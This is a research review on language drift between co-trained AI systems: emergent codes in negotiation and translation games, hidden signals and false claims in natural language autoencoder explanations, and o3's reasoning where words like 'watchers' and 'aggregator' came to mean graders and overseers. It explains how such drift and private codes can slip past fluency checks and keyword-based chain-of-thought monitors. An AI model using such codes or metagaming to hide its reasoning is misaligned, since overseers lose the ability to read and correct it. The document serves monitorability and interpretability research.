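With 64 symbols, the answering network mostly ignored the questions and used its two answers together as a name for the whole object. With twelve, the networks could have used one symbol for each property value, but they didn't, and the second answer had no meaning apart from the first. Only the last version produced a compositional code, in which each symbol has its own meaning and the meanings combine. After a question about colour, for instance, the answer "1" always meant blue. That version reduced both the vocabulary and the memory, so it doesn't show which change mattered more.

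### Negotiators that started with English

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) first trained networks to write English by imitating 5,808 dialogues. In each dialogue, two people divided up books, hats and balls, and each person had a private set of values for the items. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward a network for the value of the items it won.

When both negotiators kept learning, their messages diverged from human language. Lewis's slides about the work, *Deal of No Deal?*, include the sample line "balls have zero to me to me to me to". Facebook, where Lewis worked, wrote that the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating". The sample is weak evidence for that because, although the repeated words might have carried information, unstable training could also produce text like this.

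To keep the agents speaking English, Lewis and colleagues held one negotiator fixed and trained the other on the human dialogues once after every four reinforcement learning updates. The perplexity of human messages under the trained model rose only from 5.47 to 5.86, and some of that rise may reflect a change in strategy rather than in language.

The fixed partner had weaknesses, however. The trained negotiator beat it 7.1 points to 4.2, but scored only 4.3 against people, less than the purely imitative model's 4.7. Agents trained or programmed to maximize their score tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. This worked better on the fixed partner than on people, who often walked away.

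### Translating French to German through English

Lee, Cho and Kiela could measure drift directly in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) because their data included the correct English for every message. One network translated French into English, and a second translated that English into German. Both first learned to translate by training on transcripts of talks. Joint training then used photo captions and rewarded the first network according to the probability that the second gave to the correct German, with no reward for keeping the intermediate text in English.

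Lee and colleagues scored both languages with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. They also tried two constraints. A language-model constraint rewards English that a separate language model finds probable. Grounding rewards English that a separate image-matching model can connect to the photo the caption describes. With both, the first network's reward is

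log p(German | English) + β₁ log p(English) + β₂ log p(photo | English)

where β₁ and β₂ set the strength of the constraints.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on captions | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the German translator learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both learn, no constraint | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both learn, grounding | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both learn, language model of Wikipedia | 21.63 | 26.88 |
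| Both learn, language model of captions | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| Both learn, Wikipedia model and grounding | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| Both learn, caption model and grounding | 26.24 | 27.86 |

Without a constraint, the German score rose by 8 points while the English score fell by more than half. The German score rose by 6 points even when the English translator stayed fixed and so could not drift, and the constrained pairs produced better German than the unconstrained one. Good performance in this game therefore did not require drift, but the reward did nothing to prevent it.

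The drop in English would probably have been larger if Lee and colleagues hadn't limited each English message to the length of the French. Without that limit, the first network tended to send the same token over and over. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020), which uses the same translation game, notes that this limit caps the drift.

Most of the improvement in BLEU came from the language model. Grounding alone raised the English score by less than 2 points, which is within the variation between runs, and adding it to a language model raised the score by between 1 and 2 points. But BLEU counts matching word sequences, so it favours a constraint on fluency, and getting one important word right raises the score only a little.

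Other measurements show more clearly what was lost when a language model was the only constraint. On sentences from the talks, the unconstrained network produced 32% of the adjectives in the correct English. Adding a language model lowered this to 21%, and adding grounding as well raised it to 33%. In one caption about an old man in a black jacket, the network with only a language model left out "black", and the German didn't mention the jacket's colour either. This network's messages were slightly more probable as English than those of the network trained with both constraints, but they matched the intended meaning less well.

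The clearest change of meaning came from an unconstrained pair that used "punk" for "child". The word appeared in 15 of the 35 captions whose correct English contained "child", and the second network correctly translated it into German as "Kind". Nothing in the training data linked "punk" with children, so the pair must have acquired this meaning during joint training. Lee and colleagues saw such swaps less often with a language model and not at all with both constraints. A language model would give little penalty to "a punk sitting on a rock" because the phrase is fluent English, but an image-matching model would match it poorly with a photo of a child.

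Each constraint uses a frozen model trained on human language. The language model checks the form of the message, and the image-matching model checks part of its content. This kind of grounding works only for content that is visible in a picture.

### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) divides language drift into three kinds. Its experiments use a game in which a speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes and a listener has to pick the right one.

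Structural drift is a loss of grammar and fluency, as when a speaker wrote "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. A language model can detect it because it assigns such text a low probability. Semantic drift is a mismatch between the literal meaning of a message and the scene, as when a speaker used "tree" for the ground. Detecting it requires a model that also takes the picture as input. In pragmatic drift, the listener interprets a message differently from how a person would. Lazaridou and colleagues estimated it by subtracting people's accuracy from the trained listener's.

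A message can be fluent and true and still show pragmatic drift. Lazaridou and colleagues demonstrated this by letting the speaker send only captions that people had written for the target scene, so training could change which caption the speaker chose but not its wording. When training adjusted only the choice of caption, the trained listener picked the right scene 88% of the time and people did so 92% of the time. When training also adjusted how both networks processed images, the listener's accuracy rose to 96% while people's fell to 88%.

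In one case the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. A person could only guess which scene was meant, but the trained listener chose correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the speaker and listener might have taken the sentence to mean that Mike had a yellow hat, or even that the target image was darker. Each scene had up to five captions, so the choice of caption could carry at most about 2.3 bits, and telling two scenes apart takes only one. The message would pass both a fluency check and a comparison with the picture.

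A KL penalty helped only partly in the ordinary version of the game, where the speaker wrote its own captions. People understood 78% of the speaker's messages before it was trained for the game, 62% after training without the penalty, and 69% after training with it.

Replacing the co-trained listener with a frozen one raised the speaker's score with people from 69% to 75%. The frozen listener scored 81%, so the speaker had still learned some patterns that worked better with this listener than with people. The most reliable method left the caption writer unchanged and trained only a second component, which chose among 20 of the writer's captions. With a frozen listener, the best version reached 87% with people and 88% with the listener.

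### Language models since 2025

These early results came from small networks trained on narrow tasks, and a modern language model starts out much better at English. Sarkar, Liu and Xia (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the most direct evidence on whether this prevents drift. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter language models to play a version of *Among Us*, a game in which crewmates talk and then vote on which player is the imposter.

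English was not stable there either. When the KL penalty was too weak, the models began writing random tokens within a few rounds of training. They also stopped improving, so the tokens were not a useful private code.

When all the crewmates learned at once, they developed a working code in some runs. They sent only blank lines, so the imposter was the only player who spoke, and then they voted the speaker out. This won nearly every game in the first round of training, although it would fail against an imposter who also kept quiet. Sarkar and colleagues fixed the problem by freezing one crewmate, much as Lewis and colleagues had frozen a negotiator. Sarkar's team describes these failures without measuring the drift, so their work supports the older pattern but doesn't show how strong it is in larger models.

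Other recent projects also use frozen partners. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) trains a speaker against a fixed listener, partly to limit semantic drift. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) trains a language model against a frozen copy of itself, but replaces the copy at each training iteration. The new copy inherits any convention the model has just learned, so this method should preserve ordinary English less well than training against a partner that never changes.

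The next section covers written explanations of activations, which also come from training a writer and a reader together. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) treats the writer and reader as players in this kind of game and finds private conventions in one of two pairs.

Much recent work on communication between agents only prompts the models, without changing their weights. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) reports that pairs of GPT-5 agents succeeded at picture-naming games without forming conventions specific to their partner. They had little opportunity to form any, because each session ended at the first mistake and the agents referred to the same thing less than twice on average.

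Prompted models can still depart from ordinary English when messages have to be short. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues, 2026), one model described a picture so that another could find it among ten. When GPT-4o could use only one word, it made up a new one for 64% of a set of simple geometric scenes. When it could use two, it made up none, and one of the other models never made up words. Some of the invented words, such as "Surfdog", are easy to understand, but others, such as "Zylo", are not.

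Carmeli and colleagues also told GPT-4o to devise a concise language for the pictures. With descriptions of about ten characters, accuracy on flags was 89%, compared with 79% for ordinary English. A receiver that wasn't told about the new language scored 10 to 15 points lower on flags and 30 to 40 points lower on the geometric scenes.

But models don't always need a private agreement to exchange text that people find hard to read. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 exchanged compressed messages that used 44% fewer tokens and kept 99.7% of the original task score. The two models come from different companies, so they presumably relied on a shared general knowledge of language, as with the garbled passages that Duan and colleagues studied. Further training can reduce what models share. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*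 (2026) found that models trained separately by reinforcement learning from the same starting point became less legible to one another.

*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes testing agents on shared events, letting them reason only with terms they apply in the same way, and repeating the test to catch drift. This cut disagreement between fine-tuned language models by 51%. But the test compares agents with each other, so two agents that both used "punk" for "child" would pass it.

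## Explanations of activations trained by reconstruction

The verbalizer and reconstructor in a natural language autoencoder are trained together, much like the two translators that came to use "punk" for "child". But people also want to read the verbalizer's text, because it might show what information a model is using at a given moment.

### One round trip and its score

Anthropic builds the system from three copies of one language model. The first, the target model, stays frozen. While it processes a text, the researchers record its activation at one token, usually at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

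The second copy becomes the verbalizer. Its prompt is a fixed request to describe an activation, and the recorded activation replaces the embedding of one placeholder token in that prompt. The verbalizer writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The third copy, cut off at the layer the activation came from, becomes the reconstructor. It reads the explanation, and a small trained step at the end converts its state at the last token into an estimate of the original activation. The reconstructor never receives the text that the target model was reading, so any information it has about a particular activation must come through the explanation.

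Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the pair to minimize this loss:

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is an activation, z is an explanation the verbalizer wrote for it, and R(z) is the reconstructor's guess. The squared double bars mean that one subtracts the two lists entry by entry, squares the differences and adds them up. The average covers many activations and, for each one, the various explanations the verbalizer might write. To make the loss easier to interpret, they convert it into the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

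FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, so the denominator is the loss of a reconstructor that ignores the explanation and always outputs the average. That reconstructor has an FVE of 0, and a perfect one has an FVE of 1. If outputting the average gives a loss of 0.5 and the trained pair has a loss of 0.15 (both numbers invented), FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

Every training step updates both models on the same batch. The reconstructor's update is ordinary supervised learning. The explanation is the input, the true activation is the target, and the gradient of the squared error gives the change in the reconstructor's weights θ:

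θ ← θ − η × average of ∇θ ‖h − R(z)‖²

where η is the size of the step. The verbalizer can't learn this way, because a gradient doesn't pass through a choice between whole tokens. It learns by reinforcement learning instead, with the reward

r(h, z) = −‖h − R(z)‖²

For the open models in the study, the researchers sampled a group of explanations for each activation, scored them, and trained the verbalizer to make the better ones more likely. The reconstructor used for scoring stays fixed within each step. Between steps, the researchers train it on the verbalizer's recent explanations.

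Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nothing in this objective requires the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation's content. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object more generally that a good reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to identify the right activation, as the number on a cloakroom ticket identifies a coat, but the text can still describe the activation wrongly.

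### The warm start

Training did not work well when both roles began as plain copies of the target model. The verbalizer had never received a middle-layer activation where a word would normally go, and it wrote nonsense. In some of these early runs, the text degenerated into garble while FVE went up, which shows directly that the score doesn't depend on the text being readable English.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a supervised training stage called the warm start. They cut ordinary texts off at random points, record the activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 write a short analysis of each cut-off text. They ask Claude to list the four or five features that a language model would most need in order to predict what comes next, and to finish with the very end of the text and its role. The verbalizer then learns to produce the analysis from the activation,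 and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the analysis. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

During this stage, Claude reads the text and guesses what a model might be computing, without seeing any activations. The researchers acknowledge that their instructions steer Claude's answers and introduce unknown biases. Still, the verbalizer learns what an explanation looks like before joint training begins, and it keeps Claude's layout of short paragraphs with topic headings through the end of training.

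Joint training then raises FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps adds about the same amount. With Google's open model Gemma-3-27B, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 NVIDIA H100 processors.

This stage includes a KL penalty on the verbalizer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the penalty and a suitable starting point are together enough to keep the explanations readable. They haven't seen the training end in steganography, but they think it probably would under enough pressure. Like the language-model constraint in the translation game, a KL penalty discourages unusual writing but doesn't compare what the verbalizer writes with anything outside the text.

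The researchers had worried about a second shortcut, in which the verbalizer would copy out the text that the target model had been reading. Some explanations do quote whole sentences from the input, but the verbalizer can't copy every input in full, because many are longer than the 500 tokens available.

### Rewriting the explanations

To look for a hidden signal, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote finished explanations in several ways and measured how far FVE fell when the reconstructor used the new versions. Shuffling the points removes anything the verbalizer might have encoded in their order. Paraphrasing removes most signals in the choice between synonyms, such as "large" and "big", and translating into French removes nearly all the English wording. Each change lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow as training went on. If the explanations had relied on a code in the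 choice of synonyms, paraphrasing would have lowered FVE much more.

Two other rewrites lowered FVE substantially, and the drop may have grown late in training. One shortened the explanation to two or three sentences, and the other made it coherent by removing claims that contradicted each other. The researchers don't count these drops as signs of steganography, because both rewrites delete information. That is fair for the summaries, but the coherence result is a little harder to interpret. When two claims contradict each other, at least one is false, so the drop could mean that the reconstructor had been using false statements, or that the rewrite also removed some true ones.

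The rewrites are good evidence against a code in the wording of these explanations, but much weaker evidence against a code in their content, where false statements carry information about the activation. Suppose the verbalizer names the wrong king whenever some number in the activation is high, and the reconstructor has learned this. A faithful French translation would name the same wrong king, so FVE would hold up.

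### From rabbit to mouse

Editing an explanation by hand tests whether the reconstructor takes words in their ordinary sense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and the explanations of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout one of these explanations, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference Δ between the two results, and added it to the target model's activation at that one token:

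h → h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

with α setting the strength. At sufficient strength "rabbit" disappeared from the endings, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common ones. One new second line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The method worked only about half the time, and some of the other outputs were broken, such as a line about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the push might just have made the model more likely to write that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. The model had to give a random odd number, but its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always answered with an even number. The researchers edited the explanations so that they described even numbers as penalised instead of rewarded. The resulting push produced more odd answers than a random push did, although the edit included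 no specific number. However, the behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

Both results suggest that the reconstructor interprets "mouse" and "penalty" much as a person would, since a frozen target model responded to the reconstructions in the expected way. They are weaker evidence about the verbalizer, because a wholly false explanation containing "mouse" might have a similar effect on the target model.

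There is separate evidence that the verbalizer writes true things. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In five such transcripts, explanations referred to the language well before the model switched to it, and in one of them "Russian" appeared before the only obvious cue, the word "vodka". The researchers therefore suspected that the training data included prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers, and they later found such data.

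One objection is that a verbalizer could guess the surrounding text and comment on that, with little help from the activation. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) offers a partial answer, using models trained to hint at a secret word without ever writing it. The researchers applied verbalizers made for the original models, unchanged, to twelve of these altered copies. The explanations contained the secret word (moon, ship or snow) at 14% to 27% of positions. A verbalizer that only rewrote the text would seldom produce a word that the text avoids, though a good guesser might infer "moon" from hints about tides and craters.

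### False details and worsening prose

Many claims in the explanations are false, which anyone can check against the input text. For a passage about Korean historical records, the Opus 4.6 verbalizer got the subject right but referred to a specific chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split explanations into claims and compare each with the input. Claims about a text's theme were correct more often than claims about names or quotations, and most of the false claims were still related to the subject. The overall rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat throughout joint training.

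The same analysis found that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the explanations of neighbouring tokens. The researchers also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim did more damage on average than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim related to the subject did more damage than deleting an unrelated false one, so some false claims do contribute to the score. Both trends were noisy, so the effect of deleting a single claim is not a reliable test of whether it is true.

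These checks all concern claims about the input. An explanation may also contain claims about what the model is planning or suspects. The researchers have no text to compare those claims with, so they can only look for other evidence, as they did with the Russian answers.

Meanwhile, the prose got steadily worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find this unsurprising, since they don't reward good writing. Part of the cause may be that they applied a logarithm to the reward to limit the effect of a few extreme errors, a problem that later disappeared when they scaled all activations to the same length. In informal experiments without the logarithm, training was slower, but at the same FVE the explanations scored substantially higher for writing quality and coherence, so some of the decline in readability did not improve reconstruction.

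### How much depends on the details

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) ran a harsher audit that replaced claims with false alternatives instead of deleting them. The audit used a verbalizer that other researchers had released for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Dingeto replaced one claim at a time, left the rest of the explanation alone, and counted the claim as grounded if the reconstruction got worse by more than a set threshold. Of the 1,517 specific claims tested, between 1.6% and 4.2% were grounded, depending on the threshold. The explanations as a whole still scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

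The figure of around 2% is a lower bound because, in a control, the test detected only 28% of the topics that the activation was known to contain. Other results in the audit still support the same conclusion. The score survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend on the general subject. Simple classifiers trained on the activations recovered specific facts about three times less accurately than the gist.

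On this account, the details are wrong mainly because the activation doesn't contain them. The warm start probably makes this worse. Claude could quote from the whole passage when it wrote the analyses, so the verbalizer learned to write explanations full of names and quotations, and it has to make them up when the activation contains only a theme.

Dingeto also found private codes, though only in a small artificial setting. The texts came from story or marketplace templates with slots to fill, so the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs of standard training, the pair came to rely on false wording. One code used the sentence about a slot whose value the target model hadn't reached yet. No explanation could truthfully report that value, but the pair could use the sentence to pass on something else.

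A reconstructor trained separately, without any of the pair's explanations, exposed the codes. The share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction was between 0.53 and 0.89 with the original reconstructor, but between 0.08 and 0.23 with the separate one. True claims kept their effect with the separate reconstructor. Starting these pairs from correct descriptions did not prevent the codes. The setting is far simpler than ordinary text, and Dingeto attributes the Qwen verbalizer's failures to missing content rather than to such a code.

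On the Qwen model, Dingeto tried rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims, but it merged and repackaged its sentences in ways that raised the reward, and the audit found no improvement. Changing the target model, by adding a training term that keeps chosen facts easy to read from its activations, did work. New pairs trained on such a model in the artificial setting reported the facts almost perfectly and developed no codes. With Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, pairs reported the chosen facts correctly less than half the time, compared with almost never without the change.

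### Training from false statements

If the warm start teaches the model to describe the text, a warm start with false descriptions should show whether joint training can correct them. An independent team ran this experiment in 2026 with Anthropic's released code and Qwen2.5-7B. They used 20,000 documents, compared with Anthropic's 100,000, and their control, the ordinary version, reached an FVE of 0.70, compared with Anthropic's 0.75.

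They first tried something milder, adding Cato's demand that Carthage must be destroyed to every one of Claude's analyses. The verbalizer learned to end each explanation with it. Joint training ran for 780 iterations and removed the sentence completely in fewer than 100. In a second version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the analysis itself, for instance by comparing the momentum of a list with Carthaginian merchant networks. The share of explanations that mentioned Carthage fell to 9% after 100 iterations and 0.6% after 200. At the end, 2 of 1,000 explanations mentioned it, and neither expressed affection for it; one referred to Carthage College.

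The repeated sentence disappeared quickly because it did not reduce the loss: text that appears in every explanation cannot help the reconstructor distinguish one activation from another. The team had also capped explanations at 150 tokens, so the sentence took up room that other words could use. Joint training is therefore good at removing text that never varies, and a bias that adds the same text to every one of Claude's analyses should not last long.

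The main experiment used falsehoods that varied with the input. The team told Claude to identify the important features of each text and then write something related to them but entirely false. For an advertisement for a workshop on *arpilleras*, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages of the 14th century. Claude didn't manage to make everything false, and it nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly.

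After the warm start, the reconstructor reached an FVE of 0.33 from the false analyses Claude itself had written, compared with 0.61 from the ordinary ones. Joint training then removed almost all of this difference. To test whether the explanations had also become truer, the team ran both verbalizers on 1,000 new texts. Claude Opus 4.8 split the explanations into claims and scored each for plausibility from 0 to 1. The team called a claim plausible if it was true of the text, since nobody knows what would be true of the computation inside the model.

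| Claude's analyses for the warm start | FVE after joint training | Plausible claims before joint training | Plausible claims after joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

A verbalizer whose claims were 99.3% implausible had nearly as good a training score as the ordinary one. The ordinary verbalizer also lost almost two thirds of its plausibility during the stage meant to improve it. Joint training moved the implausible verbalizer towards the truth by less than one percentage point.

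The two kinds of output are more similar than one would expect from the percentages. One test text described a workout and broke off at "exer", partway through "exercise". The ordinary verbalizer described it as marketing of exercise equipment for elderly and disabled people, and the other as a book about exercise for rehabilitation. Both quoted "exer" as the ending and surrounded it with invented quotations.

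### Why false explanations reconstruct well

The team offers two explanations. One is that a few true fragments account for nearly all of the reconstruction. Claude kept quoting the right last word even when it was supposed to lie, and the verbalizer learned to do the same. Earlier work had found that removing the final paragraph of an explanation, which deals with the last token, ruined the reconstruction, while removing the other two paragraphs had hardly any effect. The team also trained a version on final paragraphs alone, and it reached an FVE of 0.67 after 540 iterations.

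The alternative is that the false claims vary with the input in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn. If Claude tends to invent fishing villages for texts about folk art and medieval pottery for texts about cloth, a false claim still narrows down the kind of text it came from. The team compares this with subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's preferences from data that seem unrelated to them. Anthropic's finding that related falsehoods help reconstruction more than unrelated ones fits this account. Dingeto's artificial setting shows that a pair can develop such conventions.

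The experiment with final paragraphs makes the first account more convincing, but it doesn't rule out the second, because those paragraphs contain more than the quoted word. In the false analysis of the textile advertisement, the correct word "wheat" came with an invented digression about Japanese pottery and an invented list of seven grains. Both mechanisms could easily operate together. One way to separate them would be to keep each quoted ending and swap in the false claims written for another text. If FVE barely changed, that would suggest it depends mainly on the quoted fragments.

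How bad the result looks also depends on which of the two explains the score. If the correct last word produces it, the explanation is partly accurate, and readers need to know which part to trust. The judge evidently gave the correct word little credit, since the false version scored only 0.7% for plausibility. If the score comes from regular falsehoods, the reconstructor can use information that a person cannot recover from the text's meaning. That is a hidden signal in the full sense, and no paraphrase would remove it.

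In a quick follow-up, one member of the team gave the verbalizer a warm start on a different task, quoting the last 64 tokens of the input. It did this badly, and its round-trip FVE after the warm start was only 0.19, compared with 0.35 for a new ordinary version. After joint training, both reached 0.67, and its explanations read like imitations of the source. For a text on paleo recipes, it produced a passage about a paleo cookbook with the details wrong. The researcher had limited confidence in such a hasty experiment, but like the others, it suggests that very different kinds of text can reach about the same FVE.

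These results come from one small and rather old model and a small set of documents, and Anthropic's results are better. For the Opus 4.6 version, 64% of claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. Its FVE was lower, at 0.61, so plausibility and reconstruction don't rise together from one model to the next either, although FVE is only loosely comparable between target models. The size of the gap in plausibility is uncertain because the two teams used different judges and length limits. They also found different trends during training. Anthropic found that the rate of false claims held steady, while the replication found that the rate of true claims fell steeply. A larger verbalizer may be more accurate, or the longer explanations may leave more room for true claims. Nobody has yet repeated the false start on a model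 of that size.

### How Anthropic uses the explanations

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in the pre-release safety audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. One aim was to find out whether a model recognized that it was being tested, even when it didn't write this. Explanations indicated such recognition on 26% of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to the use of their data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not check these explanations directly, but the rate fell, or at least didn't rise, when they rewrote test prompts to look more like real requests. It also changed as expected when they pushed the model's activations towards or away from the idea of a test.

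In a staged audit, an automated investigator without access to the training data had to find the hidden motive of a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to misbehave. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the explanations and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

Because the explanations contain some false details, Anthropic recommends reading them for recurring themes, giving little weight to any single claim, and looking for independent confirmation before relying on a finding. The verbalizer also writes hundreds of tokens for every activation, so explaining every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

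Anthropic's need for tools that read activations had nonetheless grown by December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a shift at Anthropic away from explaining neural networks completely and towards safety work that can produce benefits within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much better than earlier Claude models. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly, as natural language autoencoders do. Another reason is the growing number of investigations into unwanted behaviour, which often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

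## Words that change meaning in the reasoning of trained models

A chain of thought is the text that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. Developers monitor it, usually with the help of another model, for signs of what the reasoning model is planning. The reasoning model also depends on this text, because it computes each new token from all the earlier ones. The same model therefore writes and reads the text, and training changes how it does both, just as it changed the verbalizer and the reconstructor together.

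### What a reward for the answer leaves open

The best-known published recipes for reasoning models use reinforcement learning with a reward that depends mainly on the final answer. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, by Sullivan and Koller, writes the expected reward as an average over questions x of

Σ π(z | x) × π(y | x, z)

Here y is the correct answer, and the sum runs over every possible chain of thought z. The first factor is the probability that the model writes z, and the second is the probability that it then gives the correct answer. The wording of z affects the reward only through the second factor, so two chains of thought that lead to the correct answer equally often earn the same reward, even if one is plain English and the other is unreadable.

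Sullivan and Koller prove that this reward sets no limit on how far the model can move from human language. They mix the original model with an imaginary one that always writes the chain of thought people would be least likely to write, then answers correctly. As the imaginary model gets more weight, the expected reward never falls, but the KL divergence between human text and the mixture grows without limit. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written solutions, does set a limit, because a model that gives those solutions a very low probability scores badly.

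The proof shows that the reward permits drift, but training may never cause it. Training starts from a model that already writes English, changes it in small steps, and can reinforce only text that the model produces. Many recipes also add terms such as a KL penalty or a length penalty. DeepSeek found that the reasoning of its model R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. When training the successor, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which slightly lowered accuracy.

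Another theorem shows that any fixed limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. This doesn't mean that legible reasoning must reduce reward, because the measure of drift covers the answers as well as the reasoning. Suppose people get a certain yes-or-no question right half the time. A model that gets it right 90% of the time has a divergence of 0.51 from them, and one that gets it right 99% of the time has a divergence of 1.61. The divergence keeps growing as accuracy approaches 100%, even if every word of the reasoning is ordinary English.

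Sullivan and Koller accept that the drift can lie entirely in the answers, but argue that if a model writes the mistaken argument a person would write and then gives the right answer, the argument's words must have changed meaning. However, their measure would also count it as drift if a model wrote a correct argument in plain English that few people would have thought of.

Their experiments give a more limited result. They trained three small models on grade-school arithmetic, once by reinforcement learning and once by imitation of written solutions. They then cut off each chain of thought at ten points and had other models guess the answer without seeing the question. For Llama and Gemma models, which had solved fewer than one problem in ten before training, reinforcement learning produced text that was harder to follow than imitation did. For a Qwen model, which had already solved about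 60%, there was almost no difference.

Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift arises when a model has to learn something new. But they tested three models on one set of problems, so Qwen's earlier training could also explain the difference. In models this weak, a changed meaning is also hard to tell from a mistake. In one example, the Llama model confused the cost of grooming a dog with the cost of the dog.

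One possible remedy is to reintroduce a frozen reader. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) lets a weaker frozen model take over the writing at any word boundary while the stronger model trains. The stronger model's word choices stayed closer to the weaker model's than under ordinary training. This may protect meaning as well as fluency, because if the stronger model started to use a word in a private sense, the weaker one would sometimes misread it and continue wrongly, which would lower the reward.

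### Two kinds of strange word in o3

The clearest case of drift in a widely used model is o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Schoen and colleagues (2025) studied whether o3 would scheme (covertly pursue its own aims) and counted unusual words in its reasoning. By their count, reproduced in 1a3orn's *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (2025), "marinade" appeared 8,344 times as often as in ordinary text when o3 worked on science questions. "Overshadow" was up to about 60,000 times as common. o3 also used "illusions", "vantage" and "disclaim" unusually often, and in the worst passages it repeated these words in long runs with no grammar. Published excerpts from GPT-5's reasoning contain some of the same words.

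In the other kind of change, ordinary words come to refer to different things. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, March 2026) studied metagaming in o3 during part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Metagaming is reasoning about how someone outside the scenario might grade or monitor the model. For instance, a model fixing a program might reason about whether hidden tests will run after it finishes.

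Schoen and Nitishinskaya tracked four words, "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator", across five test scenarios. o3 rarely used them early in training. Later it used them more often, and a growing share of those uses referred to something outside the scenario, such as whatever was scoring or overseeing the model. Metagaming also increased in scenarios where the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase.

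"Redwood" seems to have changed meaning in a similar way. The name refers to Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization. When METR, another research organization, tested GPT-5, the model sometimes recognized that it was being tested but attributed the test to Redwood. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that their model used the name for nearly anything related to safety or evaluation, and more often than it used "OpenAI".

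Finding words like "scoreboard" required extensive manual reading. Words like "illusions" are easy to spot because a reader stops at "vantage illusions parted", where no ordinary meaning fits. A program can also find such words by comparing their frequency with that in normal text. But a sentence such as "the scoreboard may check this later" (an invented example) is fluent, and a reader might assume that the scenario contains a scoreboard. A word count could show that "scoreboard" has become more common, but to discover that its meaning has changed, someone has to read the passage around each use and work out what the word refers to.

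The same thing happened when the translators used "punk" for "child", but Lee and colleagues could compare that output with the correct English, whereas nobody has a correct version of o3's reasoning. Anyone who monitors the model by searching its reasoning for "grader" or "reward" will miss passages that say "aggregator" and underestimate how often the model's reasoning is about being graded.

The new meanings are still related to the old ones. "Watchers" is a natural word for people who might be watching, and some readers of 1a3orn's essay saw nothing odd in it. "Aggregator" is further from common usage. Readers who know the convention can follow both words, which would not be true of a code based on the choice between "big" and "large".

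### Four explanations and their predictions

The strange words could be shorthand. People writing notes for themselves drop some words and give others special meanings, and a model under pressure to be brief might do the same. The strange words could also be a private code, which a model might develop either to hide its reasoning or by accident, as pairs of models trained together do.

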